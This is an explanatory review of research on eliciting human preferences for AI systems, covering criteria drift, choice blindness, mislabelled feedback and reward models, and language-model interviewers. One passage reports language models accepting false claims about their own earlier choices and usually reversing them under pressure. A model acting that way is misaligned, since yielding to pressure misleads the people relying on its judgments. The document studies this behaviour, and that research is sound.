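In the CreativePreferences study, people had made their judgments before anyone looked for criteria. Someone building a product with a language model often has to judge outputs and work out criteria at the same time. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports that nine practitioners' standards changed as they did this, and introduces the term "criteria drift" for the change.

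The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks. A language model suggests criteria for a task, and the user edits them. The model then writes several checks for each criterion, some as code and some as instructions for a judge model. Meanwhile, the user grades sample outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those grades and shows the user how closely it matches them.

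All nine participants had experience building products with language models. They were asked to check a model that read 100 tweets, picked out up to three well-known people or other entities from each, and described each one in a sentence. The model was not supposed to pick out hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

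Participants in the EvalGen study needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and both found it very useful. Another participant, who had started with criteria, said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

Shankar and colleagues saw two forms of criteria drift. Participants sometimes wanted to add a criterion because they had seen a new kind of bad output, and sometimes kept a criterion but changed what it meant. Two had required every entity in an answer to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to accept answers in which most entities were. Another participant, who noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike", became unsure whether the ban on hashtags covered that, and said, "I think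 it's hard to know until you see it."

Fixed criteria can hide this kind of uncertainty. Two participants banned hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike", while the other wanted it to report "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the "#" character. The check suited one of them, and the other could not have fixed it by grading more outputs, because every check the tool had written had the same flaw. Another participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A system that learned from those grades would have learned a standard the participant no longer held.

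Criteria can drift because people had a preference they hadn't put into words, or because they hadn't yet formed one. A participant who adds a criterion after seeing a new fault may always have disliked such faults without thinking to say so. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may instead have formed a new view of what was good enough. Asking them would not reliably settle this, since people can give sincere but false explanations of their own choices. The study was small and short, with one simple task, and EvalGen made people start the process again to add a criterion. The study shows that criteria can drift but gives little idea of how often or how far.

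### Drift or overfitting?

Criteria drift may instead happen because people fit their standards to the few examples in front of them. If the model often gets proper nouns wrong, relaxing the rule about them makes its outputs look better without improving them.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, after a larger study. They asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for an assistant's answers. The participants wrote their criteria after reading only the request, then revised them after seeing three answers from different language models. Five language models did the same.

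Many of the changes people made to their criteria after seeing the answers were real corrections. When one answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, she added a criterion to exclude them. A teacher who thought an answer gave away too much wanted the assistant to stop after the first hint. Both were using knowledge they already had, and reading the answers showed them where they needed to state it.

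Other changes to the criteria were prompted by features of the particular answers people saw. After one answer opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should say right away whether a food is ideal. Experts whose first criteria covered nutrition or teaching began to ask for bulleted lists and an encouraging tone. The criteria of experts, ordinary users and language models became more alike, often because they described features of the same answers. Szymanski and colleagues think language models are especially prone to this problem, since they tended to base criteria on what an answer contained and could end up approving its mistakes.

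The study cannot separate learning from overfitting, because everyone working on the same request saw the same three answers. A better test would show people different answers, then have everyone judge a new set. If their revised criteria matched those new judgments better than their original criteria did, they would have learned something general. If each person's revised criteria worked only for the answers they had already seen, the drift would be overfitting.

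### Tools that revise criteria

Spangher and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their own rebuild of RL-XAR, a 2026 method in which a language model writes a rubric, looks at where it fails and tries again. Over six attempts, the rubric got better at separating popular from unpopular jokes in the set the model was learning from. The average difference in their scores rose from 1.44 to 2.10 points out of 10. On jokes the model had not seen, the first rubric remained the best, though the later ones sound more insightful because they moved away from puns and towards phrases such as "emotional truth".

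That first rubric nevertheless reached an AUC of 0.678 on the joke task with only eight criteria. The researchers' own set of 74 reached 0.689, and 101 criteria from ExperiGen, another 2026 method that proposes criteria and tests them against labelled examples, reached 0.691. A short list that someone can read and argue with may therefore perform almost as well as a long one, although all three scored below the full model's 0.747.

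Asking a person which criteria matter can help too. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic tool, on 100 product descriptions written by a language model. Using criteria the researchers had chosen themselves, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad descriptions with four checks, while SPADE caught 49% with nine. Both wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones, which would be too many for most uses. On summaries of medical conversations, both tools caught 33% of the bad outputs, though EvalGen used three checks and SPADE five.

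Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs and, if the budget allows, review them again afterwards. The first version records what the experts wanted before any output could influence them. When the charity director later relaxes a criterion, she can look back at the original, see which letter changed her mind, and try the new version on letters from a different assistant. If she still agrees with the new version after that, the change is more likely to be her own judgment than an adjustment to one assistant's habits.

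## Choice blindness: people explaining choices they did not make

The charity director can keep a record of how her criteria change, but the record is only as reliable as the reasons she gives for each change, and those reasons can be sincere but false. In an extreme case, called choice blindness, someone secretly swaps the option a person chose for one they rejected. The person doesn't object, and explains why they chose the option they had in fact rejected.

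### Stockings, faces and jam

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

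In another of their experiments, students read a passage from a novel with or without a graphic description of a baby's messy crib. The description had no measurable effect on the emotional impact students reported, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices much as an onlooker would, by picking a cause that sounds plausible. They admitted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

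The stockings experiment shows only that the shoppers as a group left something out of their explanations. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) checked each person's reasons individually. The experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After three of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. People caught 46 of 354 swaps (13%) on the spot, and at most 26% counting those they mentioned later.

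Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the genuine ones. Some people praised a feature that only the rejected face had. Others described the face they had chosen, for example by saying that the solemn woman in the swapped photo had smiled.

Other experiments have found the same effect. Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped samples that people had tasted or smelled, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of the swaps between neutral faces and 18% of those between sad faces.

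Asking people for reasons may also change their judgment. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate five strawberry jams. Trained tasters had ranked the jams between 1st and 44th out of 45, according to JoVE, a journal of filmed experiments. Students who only tasted and rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (a correlation of 0.55, according to Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*). Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed with the experts less. The same thing happened when 243 students chose college courses. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to choose.

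Agreement with experts is a questionable test, though, because a student who enjoys the 44th-ranked jam isn't mistaken about what she enjoys. The study is better evidence that asking for reasons can change people's judgments than that it makes them worse.

### Were people really wrong about themselves?

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the shoppers may have told the truth. Suppose a shopper works from left to right and switches to the next pair unless it seems worse than the one before. If all the pairs are identical, she ends up with the one on the far right. She did judge quality, as she says, and position only set the order she looked in. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views four apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person's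 choice.

A philosopher commenting on Newell and Shanks adds that identical stockings are "a virtual invitation to confabulation", because the shopper has no good reason to prefer one pair over another. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that the evidence depends on how well researchers measure awareness, but think Newell and Shanks understate the amount of evidence for unconscious influences.

This objection doesn't work against the swapped photographs, because a reason that fits only the rejected face cannot be why the person picked the other one. But people may notice a swap and not mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had confirmed the effect was real.

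Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested the objection more directly. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which swapped eight of their choices. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers told them about the swaps, they correctly identified 83% of the ones they had not reported. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and on average the participants' pupils widened at swapped pictures even when they said nothing. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for choosing the swapped pictures.

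The results were weaker in a second experiment with black-and-white faces, where people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Grassi and colleagues also acknowledge that people may work out afterwards that a picture was wrong without having noticed at the time. Still, their study makes it hard to treat every unreported swap as a failure of self-knowledge. The study is less reassuring for an overseer, because a person who knowingly explains a choice they did not make still gives a false reason.

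*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can explain their choices. Participants made 100 choices between homes described by nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in another and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw the same choices, and were paid more for accurate answers, judged the weights less accurately, so the participants seem to have known something their choices alone did not reveal.

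Accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people's ratings of their own insight did not predict it. The researchers had also named the attributes in advance, whereas the charity director has no such list when she reads a letter. Her reasons therefore deserve more trust when she compares two drafts that differ in a few obvious ways.

Confidence may be a poor guide to which reports are true. In *People confabulate with high confidence*, Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) used brain recordings to infer whether people were attending to a face or a spiral, and sometimes told them the opposite. People who then gave a false report were more confident than those who gave a true one, especially when the brain signal was weak. But the method identified the right image only about 78% of the time in calibration, so some of the confident reports counted as false may have been true.

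### Swapped answers in AI feedback

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the swap on the kind of judgment that developers use to train AI assistants. Fifty people, recruited through a website for paid studies, each picked the better AI answer in 20 pairs. Ten of these choices were each followed by a page that showed a single answer, told the participant that they had selected it, and asked for a written reason. Four of these ten pages showed the answer the participant had rejected.

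Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and let the other 182 (91%) pass. The objections came from 11 people. Wu puts the plausible range at 86% to 94%, but that calculation treats the 200 swaps as independent when each person saw four, so the real range is probably wider. Another nine people objected to none of the swaps but described them in a questionnaire at the end. As in the study by Grassi and colleagues, some people may have noticed and said nothing.

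One participant picked an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant wrote that this second answer "provides specific and accurate information" and cited the line about brightness, which was only in the rejected answer.

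Wu had language models sort the written reasons by which answer they described, then checked the results by hand.

| What the participant wrote | Wu's label | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| An objection to the swap | Detected | 18 | 9% |
| A reason that fits the answer on the page | Accepted | 42 | 21% |
| A reason that fits the answer they had really chosen | Recall | 69 | 34.5% |
| A vague reason that could fit either answer | Generic | 71 | 35.5% |

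Only 21% of the swaps are therefore clear cases of a false reason, far fewer than the headline figure of 91% might suggest. An overseer can learn almost nothing from the vague reasons, such as "Good response. I like it", whether or not they are true.

Recall reasons fit the answer the participant originally chose, so only the answer on the page is wrong. One participant praised an answer for its detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was in the answer they had chosen but not the one on the page. Wu takes such cases as a sign that people remembered their choice without consciously noticing the swap, but they may also have written from memory without rereading the page. A system could catch many of these cases by checking whether each reason fits the answer on record. That check would miss the 42 Accepted reasons, because they fit the wrong answer well.

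The experiment suggests that if a label goes wrong, through a slip or a software fault, asking the person to explain it will often fail to expose the error. Wu cites one such fault, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used training dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and only manual inspection revealed it, months after release. The 91% figure does not estimate how many training labels are wrong, because participants had already made their real choices before each swap, and companies do not normally swap answers on the people who compare them.

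Language models are not a safe replacement for the human judges. When Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected, nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu instead pressed models to reconsider a choice, the median model changed it 91% of the time.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu then measured how much wrong labels would damage reward models. The training data were 160,800 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, each labeled with the answer people preferred. Wu reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels at random, trained reward models of two sizes (86 million and 2 billion parameters) on the result, and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs.

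The main measure was the reward signal, the average number of points by which a reward model scores the preferred answer above the other one. Wu estimates from a curve fitted to the results that this lead halves when 16.3% of the labels are wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

Accuracy, the usual measure, is the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%.

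The Boltzmann formula, which turns people's choices into scores, helps explain the difference. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B. With β at 1, A leads by 2.2 points. If 20% of the labels are then reversed at random, A wins only 74% of the comparisons in the data (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%), and its lead falls by roughly half, to about 1.05 points. A still scores higher than B, and accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher.

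New errors can also be offset by corrections, which hides them in the accuracy score. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model changed its pick on about 11% of the test pairs, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6% of the pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. A developer watching accuracy would see almost no change. Wu could detect the damage by comparing several trained models with clean ones, but developers usually have no clean version.

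A smaller lead is not always harmful. Halving every score would leave the same answer on top, although it would matter in a system like OpenAI's, where several reward signals compete. To test the practical effect, Wu used the damaged reward models to pick the top answer from samples of different sizes, up to 64 answers for each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit over picking at random shrank as more labels were wrong, and disappeared at 50%. Labels reversed at random half the time contain no information, and the scores of a model trained on them partly followed the length of the answers.

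Wrong labels did the most damage on close calls. Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the clearest winner or those with the narrowest lead. Reversing the clear cases left the signal largely intact, and the smaller model changed its pick on 23% of the test pairs. Reversing the close calls nearly destroyed the signal, and the model changed its pick on 40%, almost as many as when half of all labels were wrong.

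Wu's explanation is that reward models learn disproportionately from close calls. This is incomplete, because the training formula adjusts the model most when a label contradicts what it has learned, and a reversed clear case would contradict it more than a reversed close call. Perhaps obvious differences turn up in so many pairs that the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. Subtle differences may matter mainly in close calls, where Wu's reversal left few correct labels.

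People are also least sure of themselves on close calls. Grassi and colleagues found that people were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their choice. If the same is true of people who label AI answers, the errors they miss will tend to be the most damaging ones. Wu did not ask participants how confident they were, so this is still a guess.

### When a reason is worse than none

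Suppose the assistant insists on knowing why the charity director dislikes her letter, and she says it is too long. In fact it bothers her because it sounds relieved. If the assistant shortens the letter and shows it to her, she will probably see that it still isn't right, and she will have lost a minute. But if the assistant records a preference for short letters that she doesn't have, every later letter may be worse. "I don't know" would have been a more useful answer, because the assistant would have known to keep looking.

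The risk is greater for a company collecting thousands of reasons, because false reasons can look like true ones. In Wu's experiment, reasons given after an unreported swap did not differ from genuine ones in length or writing time. If the company turns false reasons into criteria, it will train its models to correct faults nobody objected to.

An assistant can also influence people by telling them what they prefer. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe earlier findings that people liked a rejected option more after experimenters had swapped it in and presented it as their choice. Grassi and colleagues suspect that in such cases people changed their minds or forgot what they had chosen. The danger for the director is similar under either explanation. If she has no firm view yet, she may form her preference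 during the questioning, and an assistant that says "since you prefer short letters" may settle the matter for her.

There are good reasons to think she would be harder to fool than Wu's participants. Only 50 people took part, and they judged unfamiliar text with little at stake. They saw only one answer when they wrote their reasons, while professional labelling sites often keep both in view. They also agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so many may have had no strong preference. People do much better with things they know. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children caught about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate.

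The director knows the donor and has to sign the letter, so she would probably notice if someone replaced it. But the same care may do little to help her know why a letter feels wrong.

Wu suggests asking people how confident they are, repeating comparisons to check for consistency, or asking people to state their criteria before they choose. The jam study is a reason to be careful with the last method, at least for matters of taste, because thinking about reasons first may change the choice. It seems safer to let the director pick a letter, say how sure she is, and then give a reason if she has one, with both letters still in front of her. "I can't say" should be an acceptable answer. Guided interviews may help some people explain their choices better than simply asking "why?", and Nisbett and Wilson did not rule out that coaching could improve people's reports.

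If she does give a reason, the assistant can test it by changing only what she named. It could show her a shorter letter with the same tone, and a letter of the original length that thanks the donor properly before refusing. If she prefers the longer one, the assistant should drop the idea that length was the problem, however sure she sounded.

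## Interviews conducted by language models

People who can't write down what they want may still be able to answer questions about one thing at a time. The charity director might struggle to describe a good refusal letter but easily say whether it should mention the donor's earlier gifts. A language model can put many such questions to her at little expense, including some about cases she has not thought of.

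### GATE: five minutes of questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, introduced one such method, generative active task elicitation (GATE). OpenAI's GPT-4 interviewed a person for up to five minutes, then used the transcript to predict the person's judgments on new cases. The researchers tested it on three tasks: which online articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like email addresses. People disagree on all three, so the model had to learn each person's views from the interview.

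GPT-4 asked some people open questions and others yes-or-no questions. For a third group, it made up edge cases, such as stealing from a large company that would not notice the loss. Other participants instead spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences. On the article task, two more groups labelled existing articles. In total, 388 people took part, with 19 to 31 in each group.

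For each new case, GPT-4 estimated the probability that the person would say yes. A prediction of 80% scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if not. Interviews beat written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on every task, although the study was too small to rule out chance on the bread task. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing.

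The gains are modest, but the paragraphs show why questions can help. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People also overrated how much they had covered. On the article task, their average self-rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9 out of 7 after they saw the test cases.

GATE also checks what people say against judgments they make afterwards. If someone gives a fluent answer that has little to do with how they choose, the predictions should be less accurate. Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the interviews had changed people's minds. People who had been interviewed said yes to each test case about as often as people who had written a paragraph. This suggests that the interviews did not shift the average answer, but they could still have pushed some people towards yes and others towards no without changing the averages.

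### ReqElicitGym: 101 websites with missing details

Much of the later work comes from software engineering, where developers have long interviewed clients to find out a program's requirements, the things it should do. In *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025), GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, interviewed 33 students who played the owner of a hair salon or a ski resort. With a three-sentence prompt, the model drew out 61% of the requirements fully and another 13% partly. A longer prompt full of interviewing advice did worse. But the students had read a description of what their character needed, so the model only had to draw out answers they already had.

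Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ReqElicitGym*, replaced the students with a simulated client to test many models under the same conditions. They shortened detailed descriptions of 101 websites, and the 632 details they left out became the hidden requirements. These concern how people use the site, what it displays and how it looks. A language model plays the client, and the model under test asks one question per turn for up to 20 turns. A judge model records which questions reach a hidden requirement.

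The main score is a simple fraction:

share uncovered = hidden requirements the interviewer uncovers / all hidden requirements

Suppose a florist asks for a website that sells bouquets. She doesn't mention that customers should be able to choose a delivery date and add a message, or that she wants prices beside the photos, a list of the flowers in each bouquet, and a pale green background. The interviewer asks only about delivery dates, payment, returns and prices. Two of these questions each uncover one of the five hidden requirements, so the score is 2/5, or 40%.

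Another score is higher when useful questions come early. A useful question at turn *i* adds 1/log₂(*i* + 1), and the sum is divided by the total for an interview in which every question is useful. The florist's interviewer gets (1 + 0.43) / (1 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43), or 0.56. If the question about prices had come second, the score would be 0.64.

The best of the seven models, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32% of the hidden requirements. GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 turns and uncovered only 13%. No model uncovered more than about 1% of the requirements about visual style. Letting the models reason before each question helped them ask useful questions earlier, but it raised the share uncovered for only three of the seven. DeepSeek's share fell to 19%, perhaps because it asked roughly half as many questions as before.

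### How much a checklist helps

The models may have done badly mainly because they never asked about the right topics. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Chat to Interview* with OntoAgent, a system that gives the interviewer a checklist of topics. A language model builds the checklist from descriptions of other websites. During the interview, OntoAgent picks the topic most likely to matter, has the model word a question about it, and drops topics the client rejects.

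With OntoAgent, GPT-5.1 uncovered 69% of the hidden requirements. The best of the other methods, a prompt based on common interviewing mistakes, reached 52%. For visual style requirements, the share rose from under 1% in free conversation to 55% with OntoAgent. Other models also improved.

| Model | Average turns in free conversation | Uncovered in free conversation | Uncovered with OntoAgent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
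| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 64% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 69% (GPT-5.1) |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 63% |

Some models ended the interview too soon. GLM-4.7 usually stopped after four turns, although a website has about six hidden requirements on average. GPT-5.2 had plenty of turns but used most of them on topics the client had no view about.

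The checklist had an advantage because it came from the same collection of website descriptions as the test and used the same three headings: interaction, content and style. The OntoAgent study's free-conversation scores for GPT-5.1 are also identical to the earlier study's scores for GPT-5.2, so the baseline may come from a different model. Still, the jump in visual style is hard to explain unless the models had rarely asked about it. These models all came out between mid-2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may need less help.

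### When the client already knows the answer

An interview can fail because the interviewer never asks, because the person cannot answer, or because the person makes up an answer on the spot. ReqElicitGym can detect only the first of these failures. When the interviewer asks about a hidden requirement, the software gives the simulated client that requirement to answer from. Otherwise, the client is instructed to say politely that it does not care. The client therefore never has to work out what it wants and has no reason to make up an answer.

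Jin and colleagues compared the simulated client with people across 555 turns from 33 interviews. The two mostly agreed on when to reveal a requirement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect). But the interviews, 15 about a salon and 18 about a ski resort, match those of Korn and colleagues in number and subject. If they are the same interviews, the "real users" were students with a written brief, so they too had their answers ready. The comparison would then show little about clients with tacit or unformed preferences.

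Simulated participants may be least reliable where preferences are hardest to put into words. When Li and colleagues had language models play the participants, the results resembled those from real people on the article and email tasks but not on the moral task.

In one of the interviews by Korn and colleagues, a real client got stuck when the model asked how a customer would make a booking. The client wrote, "I'm not really sure, could you help me with that?" The model responded with a complete booking process, starting from the home page. This may have been the help the client needed, and examples or explanations often work better than another question. But if the model then lists that process among the client's requirements, it may have invented a preference for the client. An interviewer should record who proposed each item, and treat "yes, that sounds good" as weaker evidence than an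 unprompted request.

Some systems deliberately go beyond what the client said. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) uses a language model to extract the stated requirements from an interview and then infer plausible ones that nobody stated. Experts rated how actionable, clear and practical these were. A suggestion can meet all three criteria and still not be what the client wants, so somebody has to ask the client.

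Made-up answers are harder to catch. GATE's predictions can expose some of them, but a poor prediction does not show whether the person invented an answer, or GPT-4 asked too little or misread a true one.

### What interviewers learn from vague answers

A vague answer can be useful if the interviewer notices that it is vague. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) describes 34 spoken interviews in which one analyst questioned people who had ideas for new software. The researchers collected 232 remarks that he found ambiguous. One customer wanted an app that would show a room's walls in a new colour "taking light into account". The analyst asked what that meant and learned that the app should preserve the shading on the wall.

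Another customer wanted to know when the next bus would arrive and where it was. The analyst could not see why the position mattered, because the customer had left out his goal. He wanted to know whether traffic was causing the delay, so that he could switch to another form of transport.

Ferrari and colleagues judged that more than 90% of the ambiguities in their own interviews had led the analyst to learn something new, which was sometimes new to the customer too. They present the work as a vision of how ambiguity can help rather than as proof, but the examples are a good reason not to gloss over odd phrases.

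Ambiguity is worse when nobody notices it. A mother who wanted an automatic baby swing asked for "something that can change". The analyst assumed she meant the swing's speed, and found out only later that she meant its direction. Language models may be especially prone to this mistake, because they can find a plausible meaning for almost any phrase.

In ReqElicitGym, models rarely asked the client to clarify an earlier remark. Of GPT-5.2's classified questions, 23 were requests for clarification and 414 were about something new. Only 4% of the clarifying questions uncovered a hidden requirement. But the simulated client answers briefly from a written requirement, so its answers leave little to clarify. Clarifying questions might be much more productive with a real client.

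Clarifying also takes time from other topics. *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026) compared untrained human interviewers with live help from a language model to trained interviewers without it. The untrained group covered an average of 9.6 topics, while the trained group covered 14.5, but the untrained group asked more follow-up questions per topic (3.43 compared with 1.15). Because the groups differed in both training and AI help, the study cannot show which caused these differences.

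An interviewer can also return to an ambiguity later. In *Interview review*, Ferrari and Gnesi (2018) found that reviewing interviews revealed many ambiguities that had gone undetected. A language model could review its own transcripts and come back to the person with a few questions.

Typed interviews lose some of the clues that people give in conversation. Ferrari and colleagues interviewed a doctor who wanted software to reduce unnecessary visits to skin specialists. He then brought up wrong prescriptions, and the analyst pointed out that this was a different problem. The doctor hesitated for ten seconds before saying that the main aim was to help general practitioners recognise severe conditions. In a typed chat, the same pause could equally mean that he was answering the phone. Typing also removes tone of voice, so "that's fine" may mean approval or resignation.

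### Guiding people back to a choice

The best evidence that an interview can overcome false explanations comes from a much slower method, a spoken interview by a trained person. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the choice blindness experiment with photographs of faces. They tested 30 students and, as in the original, secretly swapped three of each student's 15 choices.

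After two of the swaps, the experimenter showed the student the wrong photograph and asked why they had chosen it. After the other swap, the experimenter put the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes about how they had chosen. The student turned it over only after the interview.

Each student first tried to hear the original question again and see the two faces as they had first appeared. The interviewer then asked what happened when they saw the pictures, what happened next, and how they knew they had decided. The interviewer never asked "why", because that invites people to justify themselves. Whenever a student started explaining in general terms, the interviewer brought them back to that particular choice.

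The method also relies on watching the person. Practitioners take slower speech, silences, gestures and a gaze into empty space as signs that someone is recalling an experience rather than theorising about it. A language model could type the same questions, but it would receive none of these signs.

After the guided interview, students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%), compared with 16 of 48 (33%) without it. These figures include swaps that students identified only at the end of the experiment, sometimes after hearing about the trick. Students detected 8 of the 25 (32%) as soon as they saw the photograph again, compared with 5 of the 48 (10%) without the interview.

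The findings call for caution, partly because the study was small and the paper gives inconsistent counts of the swaps, including totals of 24 and 46. The interviewer had made the swaps and so knew which photograph was under the student's hand. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the original experiment worked the same way and that their transcripts contain no hints about the faces, but a transcript does not record facial expressions. They also had no group that spent half an hour in an ordinary conversation about the choice, so it is hard to say how much the special technique added beyond picturing the faces again.

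Noticing a swap shows that a student remembers which face they chose, but not that they know why they chose it. Petitmengin and colleagues themselves attribute the higher detection rate to repeated recall of the pictures. They argue that such reliable memories also support the students' detailed accounts of how they decided. But a student can remember a face perfectly and still be wrong about why they found it attractive.

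Parts of those accounts could be tested. Some students described the order in which they had looked at the faces, and Petitmengin and colleagues suggest checking such descriptions against recordings of eye movements. *On the possibility and reality of introspection* (2023), a defence of the method by people who practise it, argues that the usual objections target an abstract idea of introspection and aims to see whether an actual method can meet them. Checking descriptions against eye movements would fit that aim.

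An assistant can use these questions without conducting a half-hour interview. It could ask the charity director to reread the letter from the top and say where it starts to feel wrong. If she answers "the second paragraph", she has located the fault without naming it, and the assistant has not suggested a reason to her. The assistant can then rewrite only that paragraph.

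## CoShop: users who have not yet formed a preference

Rereading the letter may help the charity director find a fault she already senses, but it won't settle whether to suggest another charity to the donor if she has no view on that yet. She may need to see a letter that makes that suggestion, or learn how donors tend to react to it, before she has a preference.

### Preferences that people form while choosing

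*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes a view that emerged from two decades of research on decisions, that people often construct a preference while answering questions about it. Economists have traditionally assumed instead that people already have preferences when they face a choice. Part of the evidence for construction comes from preference reversals, in which people rank the same two options differently depending on how they are asked. For example, many people would rather play a bet with a good chance of a small prize than a long shot at a large one, but they ask a higher price to sell the long shot. If they were consulting a fixed ranking, they should favor the same bet both times.

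Preferences can also shift during a single decision. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) gave people a choice between two job offers and measured how much they valued the features of each job before, during and after the choice. As people moved towards a decision, they came to value the features of the job they eventually chose more, and those of the other job less. If someone had asked them afterwards what they wanted from a job, they would have described preferences that the choice had partly produced.

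Researchers disagree about how often people construct their preferences. *The Synthesis of Preference* accepts that they often do, but argues that many real-world preferences are stable and that laboratory experiments may exaggerate the effect. *Values and preferences* says the answer depends on what "constructed" means, since all preferences are constructed if the word only means that context affects them. An assistant faces the narrower problem that a person may have no view about some feature until she learns more about it.

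### How the CoPref model works

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that most tests of AI assistants assume an expert user, who can answer any question about what she wants. An assistant does best on such tests by asking as many questions as it can. Their alternative, CoPref ("co-constructed preferences"), draws on earlier researchers such as Baruch Fischhoff and James Bettman, who argued that people build their preferences from what they encounter along the way.

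CoPref describes a shopper who has a target item, the one she would pick if she had a view on every relevant feature. Her preference state is the set of features she has a view on so far. It starts small and can only grow. At the end of the conversation, she judges the assistant's recommendations only by the features in that set.

The assistant can add a feature to the set in one of three ways, depending on what the shopper needs to know. With what economists call a search feature, she already knows what she wants, as people often do with price, so the assistant only has to ask. With an experience feature, she knows what she likes only when she sees it, so the assistant has to show her an example. With a credence feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, she needs an explanation first. Examples and explanations also work for search features. The same feature can be a different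 type for different people. For example, a tailor could answer a question about viscose straight away.

Saracay and colleagues use the example of buying hiking boots to introduce the problem. In the following made-up conversation, six features matter: size, price, colour, width, ankle height and the depth of the lugs (the rubber ridges on the sole). The shopper starts by asking for boots in size 39 for under $150.

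| Turn | What the assistant does | How the shopper responds | Features she has a view on |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Asks about colour and lug depth | She wants brown but has never heard of lugs | 3 of 6 |
| 2 | Shows two brown boots, one standard and one wide, and mentions the difference | She realises that her usual shoes pinch, and wants wide boots | 4 of 6 |
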